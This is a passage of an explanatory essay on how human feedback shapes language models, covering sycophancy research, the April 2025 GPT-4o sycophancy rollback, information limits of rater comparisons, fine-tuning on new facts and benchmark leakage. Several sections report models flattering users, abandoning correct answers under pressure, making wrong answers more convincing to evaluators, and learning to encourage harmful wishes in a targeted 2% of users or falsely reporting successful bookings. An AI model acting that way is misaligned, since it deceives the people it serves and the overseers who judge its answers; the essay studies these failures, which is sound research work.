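Some sycophancy predates preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. They placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how much this reduced the lead of the model's own answer.

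Every base model already deferred to such claims and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. The researchers compared pairs of claims that differed in who made them or how forcefully. In 196 of 200 cases, the finished assistant gave more weight to the same claim as its base model did. Later training also made models hold their answers more firmly, with leads about 2 to 20 times larger. A finished assistant may therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even though the user's claim moves it just as much.

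When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user instead replied with a specific wrong answer, the assistants switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The range was 12% to 52% when the user made the same claim before asking the question.

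Giving in did not always come from training on comparisons between answers. In the Tülu 3 models, it was most common after training on demonstrations, and DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it became more common at every stage. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, although it gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more during that training. Yao and colleagues looked only at the letter a model chose, so their results may not carry over to open-ended questions or to models that reason before answering.

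### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a process it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

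OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

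An invented example shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and the click signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.14. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that writes each answer half the time, this change in weighting raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 73%, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

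OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch based on that result, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings of that kind.

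In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities. In the second post, it promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates.

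Neither post gives any measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained on clicks before. Its first post describes such feedback as one of the ways it teaches its models, while the second presents the click reward as an addition in this update. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on clicks earlier, since it had collected them for a couple of years (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025, a blog entry named after OpenAI's post).

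### Wrong answers that convince

People can at least see flattery if they look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied errors that people miss even when their only task is to find them.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with RLHF in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other experiment, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people checking programs tend to write a few simple tests.

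They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, and gave them three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
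| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the rate at which people accepted wrong answers are in percentage points, and both rates rose by about 60% in relative terms. With the specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose much more than their approval did, so they must also have started rejecting more correct answers.

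Evaluators took the full three minutes per question both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so less effort does not explain the change. After RLHF, the first model made its invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Before, it had sometimes defended one option and ended up supporting the other. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58%, and its fault was much easier to find.

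When the researchers rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The time limits probably made the effect larger, since three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, but ordinary raters often work under time pressure too. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

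### Learning whom to manipulate

A model that can tell users apart can learn to mislead only some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by another language model. Some of these users gave a thumbs-up when the model supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Others wanted to book a trip and could not see that the booking had failed.

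Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the first group and telling the second that their bookings had succeeded. The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

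The formula from Shapira and colleagues helps explain why such a small group matters. Training finds the best answer for each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the information the model has about the user. If that information distinguishes the 2% from other users, feedback from the other 98% has little influence on the model's answers to the 2%. Feedback from contractors is safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

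Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

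All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harm. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but it provides little evidence of how many real people would give it.

### Newer models and their users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the latest from early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented person makes a claim, and counted how often each model failed to challenge claims that needed correction. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models failed 34% of the time when the person seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the person seemed open to it.

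Adding a paragraph that described the user raised the average rate of sycophancy by about 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. Because the profiles were invented and the messages were deliberately provocative, these figures are a poor guide to how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. But they fit OpenAI's remark about memory, and they show that a model can become more sycophantic without further training.

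There is less evidence about the effect on users. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in Science by Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which reports that sycophantic AI weakens people's intentions to act for the good of others and makes them more dependent on it. Wen and colleagues measured a more immediate harm, since their evaluators believed more false answers.

### Whether the question is to blame

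In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that better data cannot fix sycophancy, because the problem is asking people which answer is better. Raters have to combine accuracy, tone, detail and much else into one choice, and what counts as better depends on who is asking and why. Answers people like tend to agree with the user, and agreement is a simple feature, so the reward model learns it. Cheng proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead. People can check a false statement or a contradiction on its own, and every added prohibition narrows what a model may write. In support, Cheng cites methods that train only on bad answers, including one that matched PPO on mathematics problems.

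Cheng offers no new experiments, and part of the evidence is weak. The paper cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, trained with written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants, including Claude 1.3, which had a 98% rate of false admissions, and GPT-4 resisted wrong suggestions best. Asking people about errors also works only if they can find them. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether an answer was correct rather than which of two they preferred, and the evaluators still judged less accurately after the model was trained with RLHF.

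The problem remains when written rules replace people's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI grader that followed a rubric for one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to favour these values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral grader. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so most rubrics would probably have a smaller effect.

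Comparisons do not always favour agreement. In Community Alignment the preference for it almost disappears, and in the Tülu 3 models DPO made giving in less common. Sharma and colleagues also made Claude 2's reward model less biased without collecting new labels, by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. The answers it then selected were less sycophantic. When they told a model to argue for the hardest misconceptions and had the ordinary reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers, it picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

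The effect of guidelines for human raters is harder to assess. OpenAI's contractors now mark down flattery, but the company has not published figures on whether this makes its models less sycophantic. The contractors' guidelines also call for warmth, which may conflict with discouraging flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

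I think Cheng is right that a choice between two answers can accidentally reward agreement, but wrong that developers can do nothing about it within that format. The wide range of sycophancy among the 14 models suggests that severe sycophancy is avoidable. Errors that raters cannot see are harder to fix, because neither a new question nor a rule against flattery helps a rater with three minutes and no way to check the answer.

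## Whether human feedback adds knowledge

Feedback can give a model facts it lacked, a standard for choosing among things it can already do, and information about what people want. All three are knowledge in some sense, but a rater's click conveys facts much less well than the other two. A rater who cannot check whether an answer is true may still know whether it is clear, polite and on topic.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked one of Google's base models for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan. When they asked where Benedict is, it gave answers such as Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the recorded answer, Hubbard County.

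A comparison can help with the capital, because the model already writes the right answer some of the time and a rater who knows Belize can pick it. It can't help with Benedict. Choosing Texas over Louisiana reveals nothing about Hubbard County, so a person would have to write the answer down. The forms of feedback differ in this way:

| Form | Facts the model lacked | A standard for choosing | What people want |
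|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Only if one answer contains the fact and the rater recognises it | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstration | Yes | Yes, by example | Yes, as the writer sees it |
| Written correction | Yes | Yes, often with a reason | Yes |
| Expert-made task | In a worked solution, but not in a pass-or-fail check | Yes, through the check | Which problems people want solved |

Developers now hire professionals, who often write tasks of the last kind. If a physicist supplies a problem and its numerical answer, an automatic check can identify the model's successful attempts during training, but the model has to find the method itself. Written corrections can carry any of the three, although critics say these corrections fix only the failures people happen to notice.

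Knowledge of what people want is easy to overlook. A base model can write both blunt prose and flattery because its training text contains plenty of each, but that text doesn't determine which one a particular company's customers should get.

### How much a choice can carry

Information theory measures a message in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, so a choice between two answers carries at most one. Raters' mistakes reduce this. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability $p$. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors then implies a $p$ of about 0.84, and the information in one label is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing it:

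$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\approx 0.36\ \text{bits}$$

A collection of 100,000 such comparisons holds about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, about the size of 750 words of plain text. This is an upper limit, because many comparisons repeat the same information. The thousandth label in which a rambling answer loses adds little to the first 999. The result also depends somewhat on why raters disagree. If they all agreed on 46% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, which also gives 73% agreement, the average label would carry 0.46 bits rather than about 0.36.

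InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers at once, and a ranking holds less information than its number of comparisons suggests. Ranking four answers produces six comparisons but gives at most 4.6 bits, because there are only 24 possible orders. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons but gives at most 18.5 bits. Even if the contractors made no mistakes, 33,000 rankings would hold between 19 and 76 kilobytes. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

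People seem to put more information into a model by writing demonstrations than by ranking answers. The worse a model would have predicted a text, the more information the text gives it. If the model gives each token a probability of about one half, an answer of 300 tokens carries 300 bits, as much as 800 noisy comparisons. At that rate, InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations held nearly 500 kilobytes, though much of this would be the contractors' wording rather than facts.

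These figures include only what the rater adds. When a developer trains a model on comparisons between answers that a person or a stronger model wrote, the answers can contain facts that are new to the model being trained. Those facts come from whoever wrote the answer, and the rater only endorses them.

### Why a few kilobytes go a long way

Picking one of a million behaviours that a model already has takes only 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one item among a million. In principle, about 55 noisy comparisons can provide that much information. The choice then affects every conversation. For example, a model that has already learned to tell questions from lists can apply the short instruction "Answer the question instead of continuing the list" to prompts that no rater has seen.

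Facts don't generalize this way. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so identifying the right one for the town of Benedict takes 11.6 bits of information, and learning it doesn't help a model place any other town. Even if 100,000 comparisons were used only to teach facts of this kind, they could supply roughly 3,100 of them, and only if the model produced suitable answers to compare.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little information a base model needs to do well at a task. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

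$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\text{length}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. It might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the weights, all compressed. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many and reported the best they found.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three base models tested started with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. Following detailed instructions took larger programs, and the best results required over a megabyte.

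The half-kilobyte figure excludes the standard software libraries and the search that found the program. A developer who collected 4,358 bits' worth of comparisons, about 12,000 at 0.36 bits each, would not get the same result, because most of those bits would be the wrong ones. But the experiment does show that a base model needs very little change to start solving problems it had been getting wrong.

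### Drawing out and teaching

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made precise an older claim that *LIMA* (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, the LIMA researchers trained a base model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with varied questions and a consistent style of reply. The resulting model was strong at following instructions. Later that year, Interconnects took a similar view of RLHF, arguing that it doesn't add basic abilities, such as how to code, or correct subtle factual errors.

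Critics objected that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, and newer measurements partly support this. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program, so the last six points took about 275 times as much information as everything before them. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used another test, counting knowledge as superficial if adjusting only the model's output layer could bring it out. Reasoning did not count as superficial by this measure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that knowledge can be present in a model without being so easy to reach, and that adjusting the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

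They also compared models before and after all of post-training. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while extra information beyond 10,000 bits barely helped the finished version. Post-training therefore made the ability much easier to reach, but some of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training examples. Scores also rose, from 58% to 83% for another model, SmolLM3.

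A small amount of information can also lead to a new skill. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet with enough computation, a program given only those rules can become very strong by playing against itself. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model can practise millions of times, creates new abilities or only brings out ones the model already has.

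One way to test whether training added knowledge is to let the base model try a problem repeatedly and measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%. Training had mostly made successful answers more likely. Much of the early gain on such tests came from learning the required answer format, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the marking ignored format.

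Success within 64 attempts is a generous standard, because a model with a 5% chance of guessing a number correctly would get it at least once in 64 tries 96% of the time. Guessing is unlikely to explain a success rate of 23.5%, though it could explain success on some of the hardest problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time. Someone who tested the base model with 64 samples, or even 64,000, would probably conclude that the ability was new, although with enough samples they would find that the base model could already solve the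 problem occasionally. Much of the dispute is about whether to call such an ability new, but for a person who needs the problem solved, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts effectively lacks the ability.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a standard family of algorithms makes no progress on a problem if the base model never answers it correctly, because every attempt then gets the same reward. The survey suggests that training sharpens what a model can already do on familiar problems and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

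*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal model features with no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. It concluded that training had built them from scratch, though they might have served another purpose before. Other evidence suggests that training changes less. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), earlier studies found that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one of those studies, starting a Qwen model's answer with the word "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The paper itself examined one trained model on hard competition problems and concluded that training adds a few decisions the base model would not have made.

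All of this work used automatic checks, which make far fewer mistakes than raters do and can mark any number of attempts. Human comparisons are fewer, noisier and mostly about style, so there is a stronger case that they draw out abilities the model already has. Expert-made tasks, however, give a model something to practise on.

### New facts and false answers

Demonstrations can state facts that a model lacks, but the model learns them slowly, and learning them has a drawback. Gekhman and colleagues turned entries from the database Wikidata into short questions and sorted them by how well a base model, PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. They used ten prompts to collect 170 answers to each question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts,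 and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the facts it already half knew much faster than the unknown ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. With 50 passes it learned everything, and its accuracy on the other questions fell. The last column of the table covers test questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt:

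| Facts in the training set | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Often or sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had previously answered reliably. The best training set contained facts that the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others, like the capital of Toledo District. Training on these facts seems to help a model retrieve what it has already stored.

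A simple formula describes the trend across all the training sets:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the whole training set that are known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning the known half brings accuracy to about 40.6%, and then learning the unknown half lowers it to 36.4%. On question types missing from training, the effects were in the same direction but less than half as large.

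Gekhman and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as a rise in false answers, since the test questions cover facts the model should have stored earlier. They do not claim to show what happens in a chatbot. The experiment used one model and one-line questions, and it repeated the same examples 50 times, which few developers would do. It also used demonstrations, and the researchers leave open whether DPO has the same effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from other research: after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even where they are irrelevant.

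### Schulman's argument about guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted this kind of trouble in a 2023 talk. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model has already stored that fact, training teaches it to report what it has stored. If it hasn't, training rewards it for producing a confident title without any basis, and it learns to make up titles when answering other questions. Conversely, if the writer of the demonstration answers "I don't know" when the model has stored the fact, training teaches it to withhold what it has stored.

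The people who write demonstrations can't avoid these errors, because they don't know what the model has stored. Using a stronger model to write the demonstrations doesn't avoid them either. A small model that copies ChatGPT's answers learns to sound as well informed as ChatGPT but has fewer facts to draw on.

Schulman's remedy is reinforcement learning. Goldberg (2023) explains the reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The model tries its own answers, and made-up ones will usually be wrong and score badly, so in the long run it does better to rely on what it has stored or to abstain. Whether it learns to abstain depends on how answers are scored. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know",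 guessing is always better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the abstract of a talk, criticizes most benchmarks for scoring answers this way.

Gekhman and colleagues' results support the first half of the argument. Readers of Goldberg's post objected that if training updates all of a model's weights, the model should simply learn that the film is called "Solo". PaLM 2-S did eventually learn such facts, but it also got worse at recalling other facts.

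The second half is weaker because it needs someone who can tell a true answer from an invented one. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in confident answers, and Interconnects notes that developers had raters check facts for only part of their comparison data, if any. Schulman conceded that RLHF depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also pointed out that a ranking shows which of two answers is better but not by how much. The difference a reward model learns between two answers' scores reflects how often raters agree, which has little to do with how much harm a false answer would do.

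In InstructGPT's published results, the model trained on demonstrations invented things less often than the version that went on to reinforcement learning. One reader of Goldberg's post took this as evidence against the whole argument, while another replied that the result held only for the largest model. The result is weak evidence on this question because InstructGPT's raters counted inventions in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, whereas Schulman was talking about facts that a model has to recall.

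### Connecting words to the world

Some philosophers think feedback gives language models something other than new facts. They start from an old puzzle, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated in 1990 with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines each word only with more Chinese words. A language model seems to be in the same position, so one can ask whether anything inside it is about dogs or uranium, or only about the words "dog" and "uranium".

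Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some models, particularly those trained with RLHF, do represent the world. They apply two conditions from existing theories of how brain states get their meaning. A state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire, and evolution or learning must have kept the state because it carried that information. The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke was never selected to indicate fire. Natural selection did favour certain neurons in the visual system because they detect edges, so their firing when there is no edge is an error.

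Language models meet the first condition indirectly, since people who live in the world write their training text. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to argue that models meet the second. For example, pre-training may have kept an internal state that is active for towns in Belize only because it helped to predict the next word. If developers then reward accurate answers, training keeps the state because it matches where the towns really are. On this account, the state now represents a fact about Belize, and it can misrepresent one. Feedback would change what the model's states represent without adding any facts. The philosophers also think, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough, as when a model learning to predict legal moves in a board game develops states that track the board.

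*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises the objection most relevant to human feedback, arguing that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards what people believe. Raters reward answers they think are true. When they are right, a state that tracks the world and one that tracks their opinion get the same reward, so the training history can't show which one was selected. When they are wrong, the state that tracks their opinion is rewarded more, as happened when raters missed errors in assertive answers. The grounding argument looks stronger for verifiable rewards, because a program passes or fails its tests whatever anyone thinks of it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a related doubt about whether training gives a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

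Others reject the approach altogether. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that only organisms achieve grounding, through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but can't create it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions and that models lack the right kind. A reader of the blog post compared the models to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without understanding it.

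The thermometer example doesn't count against Coelho Mollo and Millière, because they say explicitly that they are not claiming models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would make a model's false statements errors about the world and not just unlikely strings of words. But a developer who wants fewer false statements would have to do the same work whether or not the model is grounded.

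### Raters as witnesses

People get most of their knowledge second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that we learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, instruments and other people's testimony, so a long chain between a mind and a fact does not rule out knowledge. They accept that models differ substantially from people in depending entirely on such chains. But *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that a text-only model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training text and feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

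A rater's comparison of answers is weak testimony. A witness who says that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District has made a claim, and a listener can ask how she knows. A rater who picks the answer with Punta Gorda in it may have recognised the fact or may have liked the shorter sentence, and the training label is the same in both cases. There is usually no record of the rater's competence either, so the choice of the Google rater who had no knowledge of astrophysics could count as much as an astronomer's. Hosseini and colleagues' trust values are a crude substitute for judging a witness, since they measure only how far a rater agrees with the rest. Raters also have to follow the guidelines of the company that pays them, so their choices partly reflect those guidelines.

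Having more raters helps if their judgments are independent. If five raters all trust a confident tone, their agreement adds little evidence that an answer is correct, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Demonstrations and written corrections resemble testimony more closely, because they contain claims. Someone correcting a model can write that Benedict is in Hubbard County and name the map that shows it, and another person can check the map before the correction is used in training. The model can't check the map. Training makes the sentence more likely whether or not the reason is good, and normally leaves no link from the stored fact to its source. In his talk, Schulman also recommended letting models retrieve and cite documents. A retrieved fact stays outside the weights, so it avoids the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured, and the user can open the page and check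 it.

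## How feedback carries test material into training

A contractor who writes that Benedict is in Hubbard County teaches a model one fact. If a test later asks where Benedict is, the model will probably answer correctly, but its answer won't show how well it knows other towns. Machine-learning researchers call it data leakage when test material, or information that gives away its answers, enters the training data. The test score then overstates the model's ability.

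A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, usually with a few hundred or a few thousand questions. These questions are a sample, and a model's score on them is an estimate of how often it would be right on all questions of the same kind. The estimate fails if the model has had special help with the sample. If $a$ is the model's accuracy on new questions, $\ell$ is the share of test questions that leaked, and $q$ is its accuracy on those, then

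$$\text{score}=(1-\ell)\,a+\ell\,q$$

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, but it has seen 30% of the questions and gets all of those right, it will score 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100%, or 72%. It will therefore beat another model that has a true accuracy of 65% and has seen none of the questions. A longer test with the same share of leaked questions would reduce random error, but the score would still be 12 points too high.

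| True accuracy | Score with 10% leaked | 30% leaked | 50% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 51% | 65% |
| 60% | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 90% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Leakage raises weak models' scores most, because they would have got more of the leaked questions wrong. If 30% of the questions leak, a true gap of 60 points between the weakest and strongest models in the table shrinks to 42.

### Test questions pasted into a chatbot

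*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning that human feedback could leak test material into training. Researchers who wanted to test ChatGPT in its first months had to enter their questions on its website, and OpenAI could train later versions on what people typed there. Leaking questions without their answers is less serious than leaking both, but Aiyappa and colleagues cite evidence that models improve at a task just from seeing text of the same kind.

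Raters can supply the missing answers to test questions. If a contractor receives a test question among the prompts and writes the correct answer, both the question and its answer have leaked. When a question has only two possible answers, the contractor can leak the right one just by preferring the reply that gives it.

Aiyappa and colleagues looked for signs of this in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. Another team had tested ChatGPT on two public collections of labelled tweets, publishing the results on 30 December 2022. Aiyappa and colleagues asked later versions the same kind of question. On the first collection, SemEval, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) over three topics was 68.7 in the original study, 81.2 for the 30 January version and 74.8 for the 13 February version. On the second, P-Stance, the February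 version gained less than one point.

This is weak evidence of a leak. The earlier team had used both collections, so leakage from its study should have raised both scores, unless P-Stance left little room for improvement. The model may also have improved without a leak. Aiyappa and colleagues acknowledge that their results neither prove nor disprove leakage, and they mainly object that nobody outside OpenAI could check.

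Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how much test material researchers had exposed in this way. They found 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late November 2022 to early October 2023, and kept the 212 that had properly evaluated the models. OpenAI's policy let it train on conversations from the ChatGPT website. From March 2023, the policy excluded text sent through the API, which lets programs query a model directly. Researchers had used the website in 90 of the 212 papers, or about 42%. Users could opt out of training, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of these researchers had.

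The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and more than half of the datasets leaked almost completely. Some researchers put correct answers in their prompts as worked examples. Others pasted in unreleased tests they had written themselves, so OpenAI may have been the only other organisation with a copy.

The total is rough. Balloccu and colleagues counted all of a dataset when researchers did not report which part they had used. About 94% of the samples come from datasets counted whole, and only 5.6%, about 260,000, come from parts that the researchers had identified as test or development sets. But the count also leaves out unpublished experiments.

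The exposure of test questions also does not prove that OpenAI trained on them. It could have used these conversations, but Balloccu and colleagues could not find out whether it did, and they left the effect on test scores to future work. How much test material enters training depends on how a company uses its logs. Suppose that researchers paste in 1,000 test questions among 100 million conversations, and the company draws 100,000 conversations at random for its contractors. On average, one test question will reach a contractor. A company that looked for difficult, clearly worded questions would pick up more of them. One that trained on the text of every conversation would take in all 1,000, mostly without a verified answer.

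### Data written with a test in view

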